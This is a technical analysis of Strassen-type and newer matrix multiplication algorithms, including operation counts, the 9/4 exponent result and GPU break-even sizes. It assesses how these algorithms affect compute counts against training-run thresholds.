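The result has U1 at the top left, U7 at the top right, U4 at the bottom left and U5 at the bottom right. In the numerical example these are again 19, 22, 43 and 50. The saving comes from chains such as S1, S2 and S4, in which each sum reuses the previous one.

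*A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a formula for how the number of additions affects the total operation count. If a method on k×k blocks has rank R and needs α additions, full recursion takes (1 + α/(R − k²)) n^(log_k R) operations, to leading order. For 2×2 blocks and rank 7, the coefficient is 1 + α/3, which is 7 for Strassen's 18 additions and 6 for the Winograd variant's 15.

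Fifteen additions per level looked like the minimum for forty years. *Sparsifying the Operators of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2020) recounts Probert's proof that no recursive method of this kind with seven multiplications can use fewer, at least in arithmetic modulo 2. Karstadt and Schwartz avoided this limit in *Matrix multiplication a little faster* (2017) by storing the matrices in another form, called an alternative basis. Before the recursion starts, the program replaces some blocks of A and B with combinations that the recursion would otherwise compute repeatedly. It does the same inside each block, level by level, and converts the result back at the end. The recursion itself then needs only 12 additions per level, the minimum for seven multiplications on 2×2 blocks in any basis, which lowers the coefficient to 5.

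The conversion takes relatively few operations because it works on the original matrices and not on the growing number of block products. Converting one matrix takes at most 3n² additions per level for 2×2 blocks, by Nielsen's general bound. For all three matrices and 11 levels, that is at most 99n² operations, or 0.3% of the schoolbook count when n is 16,384.

Treating two levels of recursion as a single step also lowers the coefficient slightly, without any conversion. Two levels of the Winograd variant take 165 additions of quarter-size blocks. Dumas and colleagues report a version that takes 156, which gives a coefficient of about 5.73.

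### The break-even size in operations

Applying Strassen's method at one more level reduces the operation count if the block product it avoids takes more operations than the extra additions. A block product takes as many operations as 2h − 1 block additions, where h = n/2, and Strassen's method needs 14 extra block additions. These are equal when h = 7.5, or n = 15. Since n must be even to split in half, the smallest size at which Strassen's method saves operations is n = 16, where it needs 7,872 and the schoolbook method needs 7,936.

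The same calculation works for the other forms:

| Form | Additions per level | Extra additions over schoolbook | Coefficient at full recursion | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen (1969) | 18 | 14 | 7 | 15 |
| Winograd variant | 15 | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| Alternative basis | 12 | 8 | 5 | 9, before conversion |

These figures depend slightly on how one counts the schoolbook method's operations. On a chip that starts each running sum at zero, a schoolbook product takes exactly 2n³ operations, and the break-even size for Strassen's method is 18 instead of 15. Both sizes are hundreds of times smaller than the main dimensions of a large language model. The size at which Strassen's method starts to save time is much larger, because a chip's speed also depends on how fast it can move numbers to and from memory.

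For 256×256 matrices, Huss-Lederman and colleagues calculate that the Winograd variant takes 38.2% fewer operations if it stops recursing at 8×8 blocks, near the break-even size, than if it continues to single numbers.

### How much each level saves

A matrix size of n = 16,384 is typical in large models and easy to halve repeatedly. At this size, the schoolbook method takes 2n³ − n² operations, or about 8.8×10^12. The table gives the number of operations performed as a fraction of that total. The "(7/8)^d" column gives the fraction without the extra additions.

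| Levels (d) | Size of remaining blocks | (7/8)^d | Strassen, 18 additions | Winograd variant, 15 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 0.670 | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 5 | 512 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.230 | 0.302 | 0.288 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.540 | 0.462 |

At this size, the extra additions add so little that multiplying the nominal count by 7/8 for each level, for up to five levels, comes within half a percent of the performed count. This shortcut is less accurate for smaller matrices. At n = 1,024, five levels of Strassen's method perform 0.550 times the nominal count, and the shortcut is about 7% too low.

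The lowest count comes from recursion down to 8×8 blocks. Strassen's own form then uses 0.302 times as many operations as the schoolbook method (a 3.3-fold reduction), and the Winograd variant uses 0.288 times as many (3.5-fold). An alternative basis lowers this to between 0.273 and 0.276 (about 3.6-fold), depending on how many operations the basis conversion takes. So at this size, even a developer who didn't care about speed could not reduce the count much more than 3.5-fold with Strassen's method and its close relatives.

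Continuing the recursion down to single numbers raises the operation count again, to 54% of the schoolbook count, although the number of multiplications keeps falling, to 15% of the schoolbook number. Full recursion therefore cuts the multiplications more than sixfold at this size, but applying that reduction to all operations, which a compute threshold counts, would understate them by a factor of about 3.5.

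The operation count depends on more than the number of levels, because a program may apply the method to only some of the block products. Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, apply each further level to four of the seven products and use the schoolbook method for the other three, which keeps the memory needed constant. If a product takes a fraction x of the schoolbook operations, adding a level changes the fraction to (4x + 3)/8, ignoring additions. The fractions are 0.875, 0.813 and 0.781 for one to three levels and never fall below 0.75. A developer who reports "three levels" could therefore mean a saving of 33%, if every level is applied to all seven products, or 22%, if further levels are applied to only four.

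Dayton and Baker's tables count a schoolbook product as n³ operations instead of 2n³, but count the block additions in full. This leaves the fractions above unchanged but makes the extra additions look twice as important as they are.

### Odd and rectangular matrices

The formulas so far assume square matrices that halve evenly at every level, but matrices in practice may have an odd number of rows or columns. One can pad them with zeros, which do not change the result, and remove the extra rows and columns afterwards. The number of operations depends heavily on the amount of padding. Padding a matrix of size 16,385 to the next power of two, 32,768, would multiply the number of operations by about seven. Even with recursion down to 8×8 blocks, Strassen's method would then take 2.1 times as many operations as the schoolbook method on the original matrix.

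For five levels of recursion, the size only has to be a multiple of 32, so padding 16,385 to 16,416 is enough and raises the count by about 0.6%. A program can also pad during the recursion, adding one row or column of zeros whenever a dimension is odd. Huss-Lederman and colleagues instead used "peeling", which sets aside the last row or column of an odd-sized matrix, applies the fast method to the rest, and adds the missing contributions at the end. At size 16,385, this extra work is about 0.02% of the schoolbook count.

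Rectangular matrices need no special treatment as long as all three dimensions are even. For an m×k matrix times a k×n matrix, one level of Strassen's method saves operations if

5·(1/m + 1/k + 1/n) < 1

For the Winograd variant, the 5 becomes a 4. When all three dimensions are equal, these conditions again give break-even sizes of 15 and 12. The smallest dimension matters most, but the other two also count. Huss-Lederman and colleagues give the example of multiplying a 6×14 matrix by a 14×86 matrix, where the Winograd variant uses slightly fewer operations than the standard method even though 6 is only half the break-even size for square matrices.

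The products in a language model are usually rectangular. In GPT-3, one weight matrix in each layer has 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns. When this matrix multiplies the lists of numbers for 2,048 tokens, five levels of Strassen's method take 0.520 of the schoolbook operations, compared with 0.515 for the square matrices in the table. The method saves less in the attention step, because that step compares tokens using lists of only 128 numbers each. For a 2,048×128 matrix times a 128×2,048 matrix, five levels take 0.624 of the schoolbook operations. A count that applies the square-matrix fraction to every product in a run will therefore be somewhat too low.

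### Trading multiplications for additions

Some methods reduce the number of multiplications without reducing the total number of operations. The best known is a trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. Strassen mentions it as a way of "trading roughly half of the multiplications for additions and subtractions". It is unrelated to the 15-addition variant that also carries Winograd's name.

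The trick applies to a single entry of the result, which comes from a row x of A and a column y of B. For a row and a column of two numbers each:

x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)·(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2

In the running example, the top left entry comes from the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7), and the formula gives (1 + 7) × (2 + 5) − 2 − 35 = 19. This takes three multiplications, one more than the schoolbook method. But x1·x2 depends only on the row and y1·y2 only on the column, so a program can compute each once and reuse it for a whole row or column of results. The same method works for longer rows and columns, taking two numbers at a time from each.

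For two n×n matrices with n even, the trick takes n³/2 + n² multiplications, about half the schoolbook number, and 3n³/2 + 2n² − 2n additions, about 1.5 times the schoolbook number. The total is 2n³ + 3n² − 2n operations, slightly more than the schoolbook total of 2n³ − n². At n = 16,384 the difference is about 0.01%.

Unlike Strassen's method, the trick cannot achieve a real saving by working on blocks. Expanding the bracketed product gives the term y2·x2, where the formula needs x2·y2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the formula fails on blocks. One can tell whether a new method lowers the operation count by checking whether it has lower rank than the schoolbook method and keeps every factor from A to the left of every factor from B.

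Doubling the number of multiplications gives an accurate operation count for the schoolbook method, where almost every multiplication comes with one addition. For a run that used Winograd's trick throughout, it would give about half of the operations the chips performed.

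## How much further newer algorithms could lower the count

Strassen's method and its close relatives can cut the operations in a 16,384×16,384 product about 3.5-fold at most. Later work could lower the count further in two ways. One is a better block scheme, which programmers can use like Strassen's but which needs fewer block products than repeated Strassen for a grid of the same size. The other is a lower exponent ω, which describes how the operation count rises as matrices grow without limit. In 2026 ω fell from 2.371 to 9/4, but no chip can use the algorithms behind that result, and the usable block schemes have barely improved on Strassen's.

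### Small schemes that programs can run

The schoolbook method needs mkn block products and a scheme of rank R needs R, so one step of the scheme multiplies the number of products by R/(mkn). The first five schemes below come from a list by Zhu and colleagues.

| Scheme | Origin | R/(mkn) | Saved by one step | Exponent if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,2,2;7⟩ | Strassen, 1969 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 2.807 |
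| ⟨3,3,3;23⟩ | Laderman, 1976 | 0.852 | 14.8% | 2.854 |
| ⟨3,4,5;47⟩ | AlphaTensor, 2022 | 0.783 | 21.7% | 2.821 |
| ⟨4,4,5;63⟩ | AlphaTensor, 2022 | 0.788 | 21.3% | 2.836 |
| ⟨4,4,4;49⟩ | Strassen at two levels | 0.766 | 23.4% | 2.807 |
| ⟨4,4,4;48⟩ | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 0.750 | 25.0% | 2.792 |

One step of the later schemes saves 15 to 25% of the multiplications, compared with 12.5% for Strassen's, but most of the difference comes from dividing the matrices into a larger grid. Two levels of Strassen's algorithm divide each matrix into a 4×4 grid and need 49 products, a saving of 23.4%. The best newer scheme for that grid needs 48, which is 2% fewer.

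The last column adjusts for the size of the grid by giving the exponent that results from applying a scheme repeatedly, 3·log R / log(mkn). By this measure Laderman's scheme and both of AlphaTensor's are worse than Strassen's, but they can still be the better choice for a matrix whose dimensions are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 4. A 3×3 scheme would need 21 products or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. The fewest anyone has found is 23, and nobody has proved that this is the minimum. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams says that even the 3×3 case has not been fully solved.

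AlphaTensor, an AI system from Google DeepMind, searches for matrix multiplication schemes by playing a game. Its best-known scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It gives wrong answers for the numbers in a training run, so a developer could not use it to justify a lower operation count.

The 48-product scheme came from AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. A user on the chat forum for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, expanded the formula with algebra software and found that it matched the ordinary product. AlphaEvolve's version used complex numbers, which would have cancelled the saving for matrices of real numbers, but other researchers soon found versions that used ordinary fractions instead. Dumas and colleagues have since worked on making 48-product schemes practical.

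Replacing 49 products with 48 affects very few training runs. If a developer used two levels of Strassen for every matrix product, runs with a nominal count of up to about 1.31×10^25 would perform fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. With one step of the 48-product scheme, that limit rises to about 1.33×10^25, so only runs between those two figures would fall below the threshold because of the newer scheme. Five steps of the 48-product scheme would need about 10% fewer block products than the equivalent ten levels of Strassen.

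Searches have also found more schemes to choose from. Zhu and colleagues put the number of usable ones at around a hundred, thanks mainly to AlphaTensor. Other work reduces the additions without changing the number of multiplications. For example, Nielsen's 2026 scheme for 3×3 matrices still needs 23 multiplications but only 52 additions. Saving additions hardly lowers the total operation count when the blocks are large.

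### What the exponent measures

*A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) defines ω as the smallest number such that, for every ε above zero, two n×n matrices can be multiplied in at most a constant times n^(ω+ε) operations. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and no method can go below 2 because the result has n² entries.

The definition of the exponent places no limit on the constant factor and, in practice, ignores additions. "Multiplications are everything," the computer scientist Chris Umans says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). For example, the Winograd variant needs fewer additions than Strassen's original form but has the same exponent, because the exponent depends only on the rank and the grid.

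| Date | What was known about ω | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | below 2.81 | Strassen's scheme, repeated |
| 1979 | at most 2.7799 | schemes with an error that can be made as small as one likes |
| 2014 | below 2.37287 | laser method |
| 2025 | below 2.371339 | laser method |
| August 2026 | below 2.371177 | laser method, with help from AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | below 2.258 | polynomial products (OpenAI) |
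| October 2026 | at most 9/4 | polynomial products (OpenAI) |
| 24 November 2026 | exactly 9/4 | a matching lower bound (OpenAI) |

The laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986, combines many copies of an identity that computes several products together, then extracts separate matrix products from the result. Every improvement to the exponent over the next forty years used this method, and the last ones were tiny. Lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 would reduce the count at n = 16,384 by about 0.16%, even if the constants stayed the same.

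OpenAI then used a different approach. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists the proof that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Several researchers soon simplified and extended the proof, among them Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues. Their paper, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), covers every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), including the real numbers. The original proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct them. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is one of the works that supply an algorithm.

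### From polynomials to a block scheme

Pass (2026) gives another explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Pass starts with polynomials because multiplying them resembles multiplying matrices. In both, each number in the result is a sum of products, with one factor from each input. Pass then looks for ways to compute many polynomial products with fewer multiplications.

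Suppose a polynomial A has to multiply four others, P1 to P4, and all five have two coefficients. Instead of doing four multiplications, multiply A by these three combinations:

- P1 − z·P2
- P2 − z·P3
- P3 − z·P4

Adding the first result, z times the second and z² times the third cancels the middle terms and leaves A·P1 − z³·A·P4. A·P1 contains no power of z above z², and z³·A·P4 has none below z³, so the two do not overlap and both products can be read off. A·P1 and the first result then give A·P2, and A·P2 and the second result give A·P3, so three multiplications produce all four products.

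This saves nothing yet, because each combination has three coefficients instead of two, so the three combinations have nine in total, while the four original polynomials had eight. The saving comes from making the chain longer, which moves the two surviving terms further apart and leaves a row of zeros between them. Pass uses that gap to compute part of one more product. A symbol ε marks the extra product so that it does not interfere with the others, and a standard technique removes the symbol at the end. In general, c multiplications now give c + 2 products, one of them partial, but each combination has one extra coefficient.

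Pass then repeats the trick in many variables, so that the gain multiplies. Further steps let each product have its own left factor, where so far all of them shared A. Combining three copies of the construction, with the roles of the two inputs and the output exchanged, shrinks all three dimensions of a matrix product at once. The result is a scheme of the same kind as Strassen's, with a v×v grid and fewer products than v^τ, for any τ above

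(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The logarithm in the numerator measures the growth in length, and the one in the denominator measures the gain in products. For c = 2 the formula gives 3, the same as the schoolbook method. For c = 10 it gives about 2.367, lower than anything the laser method achieved. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the whole expression approaches 9/4.

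### Why the exponent cannot go lower

Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4, and OpenAI's November manuscript proved that no other kind can either.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows.

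The number 9/4 comes from a geometric proof that treats a matrix product as three locations, with each pair sharing an index, and gives each index a weight equal to the distance between its two locations. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the decisive case, in which the locations are the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the weights of the three indices add up to 6. One bit shared by all three tips has a weight of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

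OpenAI also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Maier, the statement that Lean checks covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counted as one unit and the output required to equal the matrix product exactly, and concludes that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. A FLOP count includes the same operations, although the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a chip rounds. In December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that an independent rebuild of the proof, about 258,000 lines long, passed two separate checking programs.

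A shorter Lean proof of about 3,600 lines accompanies Pass's paper. It covers only the upper bound and counts additions as well as multiplications. It confirms that the scheme's coefficients are ordinary fractions, so a program using the scheme would not need complex numbers.

### Galactic algorithms

Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its operation count includes enormous constant factors that the exponent does not reflect. Theorists use the word for algorithms that are faster than others only at sizes nobody will ever need.

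A method that takes K·n^(9/4) operations would take fewer than the schoolbook method, which takes about 2n³, only if K were less than 2n^(3/4). At n = 16,384, K would have to be below about 2,900, or below about 830 to improve on the best variants of Strassen. If K were a million, the method would take fewer operations than the schoolbook method only when n exceeded about 40 million, which is far larger than the dimensions of a language model's weight matrices.

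Pass's algorithm is much further from practical use than that. The inequalities in the proof suggest that the grid needs more than 10^100 blocks on each side just to beat Strassen's exponent, let alone approach 9/4. A matrix must have at least that many rows before the scheme can save even one block product, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A more careful construction could probably make the grid much smaller, but still too large to be useful.

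A developer therefore can't cite ω to claim that it performed fewer operations. For n = 16,384, n^(9/4) is about 3×10^9, nearly 3,000 times lower than the schoolbook method's operation count, but no known program multiplies matrices of that size in anything close to that number of operations.

### The floor at a real matrix size

OpenAI's manuscript also contains a bound for matrices of a fixed size, which does not depend on any hidden constant. (The Lean proof does not include this part.) As Maier reports it, any method for multiplying two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 16,384, which is 2^14, the figures are:

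- schoolbook method: n³ = 2^42, or about 4.4×10^12 multiplications
- Strassen down to single numbers: 7^14, or about 6.8×10^11
- the 48-product scheme down to single numbers: 48^7, or about 5.9×10^11
- OpenAI's lower bound: 2^30.5, or about 1.5×10^9

The best runnable scheme in this list cuts the number of multiplications 7.5-fold, while the theorem would allow a cut of nearly 3,000-fold. Because the theorem sets no minimum for additions, it would allow an even larger cut in the total operations that a threshold counts. The lack of good algorithms limits the saving today, and a regulator cannot rely on the theorem to ensure that this limit will last.

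The new bound is also only a little more than twice an older one at this size. Maier mentions an earlier result by Markus Bläser that about 2.5n² products are required, which is 6.7×10^8 for n = 16,384. The proof that ω is 9/4 settled the exponent for arbitrarily large matrices, but it changed much less for the matrices in a training run.

A small scheme of much lower rank would be the discovery most relevant to a compute threshold. A 4×4 scheme with 40 products, for example, would save 37.5% of the operations with one step and 61% with two. With one step, a run with a nominal count of 1.6×10^25 would only just reach the EU's threshold. Nobody has ruled out such a scheme. An exponent of 9/4 excludes only 4×4 schemes with fewer than 23 products, since repeating one with 22 would give an exponent of 2.23. Other lower bounds are stronger for grids this small, but they do not exclude 40 either.

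Anyone assessing such an announcement can compare the scheme's R/(mkn) with that of repeated Strassen on a grid of similar size, and check that the scheme works for real numbers and on blocks.

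## Judging whether a training run can gain from these algorithms

Developers pay for chip time, so few will use a Strassen-type algorithm unless it makes training faster. Strassen's method reduces the number of operations for matrices of size 16 or more, but it starts to save time only at a size of about 1,900 on one recent chip and about 15,000 on another. To assess a developer's claim to have used such a method, a reviewer therefore needs to know which chips the run used and how large the matrices on each chip were.

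### Why fewer operations can take longer

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that can only multiply matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Block additions run on the chip's slower general-purpose units. For the H100, a common training chip, Nvidia's datasheet lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for the general-purpose units in 32-bit arithmetic. The tensor cores reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format widely used in training. Each extra addition therefore takes at least about 15 times as long as an operation that Strassen's method saves.

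Moving the data takes even longer. To encode a matrix for one level of Strassen's method, the chip reads four blocks from memory, performs five block additions and writes seven blocks back, which is less than half an addition per number moved. The H100's memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers. The general-purpose units could perform 20 additions in the time it takes to move one number, so they are idle for most of the encoding step.

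This problem barely affects a schoolbook product at n = 16,384, because it performs almost 11,000 operations for every number the chip must read or write. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) attributes the poor results of Strassen's method on ordinary processors to extra data accesses of this kind, and proposes chips designed for the method.

### The break-even size in time

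Zhu and colleagues give an inequality for deciding when a scheme saves time. Let the first matrix have M rows and K columns, and the second K rows and N columns. As before, the scheme cuts them into grids of m×k and k×n blocks and needs R block products. F is the chip's peak speed for matrix multiplication, and β is the number of matrix entries that its memory can move per second. The scheme is faster than the schoolbook method if

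2MKN·(1 − R/(mkn)) / [MK·(1 + R/(mk)) + KN·(1 + R/(kn)) + MN] > F/β

The numerator is the number of operations saved. The denominator is the number of entries moved, and its three terms come from three steps:

- Encoding the first matrix reads its MK entries and writes R/(mk) times as many.
- Encoding the second matrix does the same with its KN entries.
- Decoding writes the MN entries of the result. FalconGEMM, the software that Zhu and colleagues built, combines the block products while they are still on the chip, so it never sends them to memory.

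The right-hand side, F/β, is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to move one entry.

For two square matrices of size n and one level of Strassen's method, the saving is an eighth of 2n³ operations, or n³/4. The chip moves 2.75n² entries for each of the two encodings and n² for the result, 6.5n² in total. The inequality then reduces to

n/26 > F/β

A program that did send the block products to memory would move 8.25n² entries, and the 26 would become 33.

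The table applies this to five combinations of chip and number format. BF16 numbers take two bytes each and FP8 numbers take one. The H20's figures and the A100's bandwidth come from Zhu and colleagues, and the A100's speed is the one given earlier. The Rubin chip's figures come from NVIDIA's preliminary specifications for its HGX systems.

| Chip and format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | F/β | Break-even size |
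|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, BF16 | 148 | 4.0 | 74 | 1,900 |
| A100 (40 GB), BF16 | 312 | 1.6 | 390 | 10,100 |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 3.35 | 590 | 15,400 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 22 | 364 | 9,500 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 22 | 795 | 20,700 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules, which limited its arithmetic speed but left it with fast memory. It therefore suits Strassen-type algorithms far better than the chips most American developers train on, and several of the best published results come from it.

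The H100's datasheet lists a BF16 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training reaches at most half that speed. Using the larger number would double the break-even size, and would also double a hardware-based compute count if the utilisation figure was based on the lower peak.

An H100 running at peak speed would take 8.9 milliseconds to multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices by the schoolbook method. One level of Strassen's method would remove 1.11 milliseconds of multiplication but add 1.04 milliseconds of data movement, so the product would finish less than 1% sooner. On an H20, the schoolbook method would take 59.4 milliseconds. Strassen's method would remove 7.4 milliseconds of multiplication and add 0.9 milliseconds of data movement, so the product would finish 11% sooner.

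These sizes are only estimates. A chip rarely sustains its peak speed, and a lower F lowers the break-even size. A program can also overlap some of the data movement with arithmetic by encoding one block while it multiplies another. But the inequality leaves out the time lost in starting extra steps and dividing the work unevenly among a chip's processors.

The inequality seems to underestimate how large matrices must be for larger schemes to break even. For two levels of Strassen's method, applied as the single scheme ⟨4,4,4;49⟩, it gives a break-even size of about 19.5·F/β. This is smaller than for one level because the second level nearly doubles the operations saved but increases the entries moved by only 40%. In practice, decoding 49 products on the chip takes more of its small fast memory, and the programs tested so far have often needed larger matrices for two levels than for one.

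### Speed tests on real chips

Early GPU programs for these algorithms performed the encoding, multiplication and decoding as separate steps, which moved a lot of data. *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020) instead added the blocks as the chip loaded them for multiplication. On Nvidia's V100 chip, one level of Strassen's algorithm was faster than the standard library from n = 1,536, whereas the best earlier program had needed an n of at least 7,168. Two levels matched the library's speed at n = 7,680.

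They tested 32-bit arithmetic, which the V100 performs on its general-purpose units at 15.7 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the inequality above gives a break-even size of about 1,800, close to what they measured. The V100's tensor cores are eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which raises the calculated break-even size to 7,200. Tensor cores made ordinary matrix multiplication so fast that Strassen's method lost most of its advantage. As late as 2024, *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* justified assuming the schoolbook method on the ground that standard libraries often beat any fast method at the matrix sizes used in deep learning.

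FalconGEMM, released in May 2026, reduces data movement further. It reads each block once and writes out all the sums that include it, then multiplies and decodes in a single step. A cost model based on the inequality picks a scheme for each layer, or the schoolbook method if it predicts that no scheme will help.

An inefficient implementation can easily lose these gains. When Zhu and colleagues multiplied matrices of size 4,096 on an H20, their first version needed 28 rounds of work instead of 23 because the work did not divide evenly among the chip's 78 processors. A second version divided the work evenly but read from scattered parts of memory. The chip reached its power limit and lowered its clock speed from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz, a loss of about 11%, which is almost as much as one level of Strassen's method can save. They had to reorder the work again to avoid this.

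The final version of FalconGEMM was tested on 960 matrix products from the layers of two language models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B) and a video generator (HunyuanVideo), with between 512 and 20,480 tokens at a time. On each of five devices (the H20, the A100 and three server processors), it was on average between 7.5% and 17.9% faster than the best standard library. On just the products for which it selected a fast scheme, the gains were 11.1% to 17.9%.

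Some of that gain may come from weaknesses in the standard libraries. One level of Strassen's method saves an eighth of the operations, so it can make a matrix product at most 14.3% faster (8/7 is 1.143). In a separate test on the H20, restricted to one level, FalconGEMM was up to 17.1% faster than Nvidia's library, so the library must have been running below its best speed at some sizes.

FalconGEMM also sped up whole models during prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. The average gain was 11.5% on the H20 in FP8, 12.2% on the H20 in BF16 and 18.1% on the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic. On the H20 in FP8, FalconGEMM used a fast scheme for 97.9% of the layers in HunyuanVideo, 85.7% in Qwen3.5 and 57.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Prefill resembles the forward pass of training because it processes many tokens at once. But none of these GPU tests covers 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic on a chip like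 the H100, where F/β is high.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) did test such chips in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, and their September results are much less favourable. They compared one level of a Strassen-type algorithm with ordinary FP8 multiplication on four layer shapes used in serving language models. The fast version was 3.2% to 8.0% faster on the H20. It was 11.3% to 21.2% slower on the H100, and 9.9% to 15.4% slower on the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. All twelve differences were larger than the measurement noise. The paper attributes the losses to encoding and decoding, and the three chips rank in the order the inequality predicts.

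*Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (Jangda, 2026) presents SubCuber, a compiler that generates GPU programs for Strassen-type algorithms and overlaps the additional memory accesses with computation. The paper reports that on the A100 and H200 these programs were up to 12% faster than Nvidia's libraries with one level of recursion and up to 22% faster with two. Matrix multiplication in models such as Llama 3 405B became up to 16% faster.

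The two H200 results are compatible. Jangda used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, while Xie and colleagues used 8-bit numbers, which the chip multiplies twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their encoding also rounds the sums to eight bits. Jangda's figures are maxima over both chips and both formats, so they show what is possible with favourable matrices but are a poor guide to the average layer.

How well a program is written can matter more than which chip it runs on. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) describes programs for 8-bit integers on the H20. At n = 4,096, the first versions took two to three times as long as the ordinary product with one level of recursion and 28 times as long with two. After the researchers moved the block additions into a separate step, one level took 89% to 92% of the ordinary time and two levels took 81% to 86%. Based on operation counts alone,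 the figures would be 87.5% and 76.6%.

The table converts all these results into changes in speed relative to ordinary multiplication.

| Test | Chip | Number format | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | V100 | 32-bit | up to +11% | up to +19% |
| Jangda | A100, H200 | 16- and 32-bit | up to +12% | up to +22% |
| Xie and colleagues, fp8 | H20 | 8-bit | +3% to +8% | – |
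| Xie and colleagues, fp8 | H200 | 8-bit | −15% to −10% | – |
| Xie and colleagues, fp8 | H100 | 8-bit | −21% to −11% | – |
| Xie and colleagues, integers | H20 | 8-bit | +9% to +12% | +16% to +23% |

FalconGEMM is not in the table because it chooses among many schemes instead of using a fixed number of levels.

### What changes in training

All the tests on language models measured inference, where the weights stay fixed, so a program can encode them once in advance and reuse the result for every prompt. FalconGEMM did this in its tests on whole models. In training, the weights change at every step, so the program has to re-encode them each time.

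For square matrices, removing the weight encoding from the inequality lowers the break-even size from 26·F/β to 15·F/β, or from about 15,400 to about 8,900 on an H100 in BF16. A training program can get part of this reduction by processing each batch in several portions, because the weights stay the same until the end of the batch and it can reuse their encoding.

Strassen's original form can also reduce the work of encoding, because it needs the same seven sums from a matrix whether that matrix is the left or the right factor. For instance, M6 uses A21 − A11 and M4 uses B21 − B11. A layer's three products in training involve only its inputs, its weights and the gradients it receives. If a program transposed two of these products, it could encode each matrix once and use the encoding twice. In theory, this brings the break-even size in training back down to 15·F/β. But the program would have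 to keep the encoded inputs from the forward pass until the backward pass, and they take 1.75 times as much memory as the originals.

Large developers also divide their models among many chips, and each chip then multiplies smaller matrices. For one level of Strassen's method, the inequality is equivalent to

11/M + 11/N + 4/K < β/F

In the forward pass, M is the number of tokens a chip processes at once, K is the number of inputs to the layer, and N is the number of outputs computed on that chip. Each term on its own must be smaller than the right-hand side, so increasing the other dimensions can't make up for one that is too small. On an H100 in BF16, M and N must therefore each exceed about 6,500, and K must exceed about 2,400.

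Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, has weight matrices with 16,384 inputs and 53,248 outputs. If one H100 held one of these matrices whole, one level of Strassen's method would save time in the forward pass once the chip processed more than about 8,850 tokens at once. With 16,384 tokens, it would save about 4% of the multiplication time. If the developer divided the outputs among eight chips, each would compute 6,656 of them, and the method would not save time in the forward pass with any number of tokens. It could still save a little time in one of the backward pass's two products, but only with more than 26,000 tokens.

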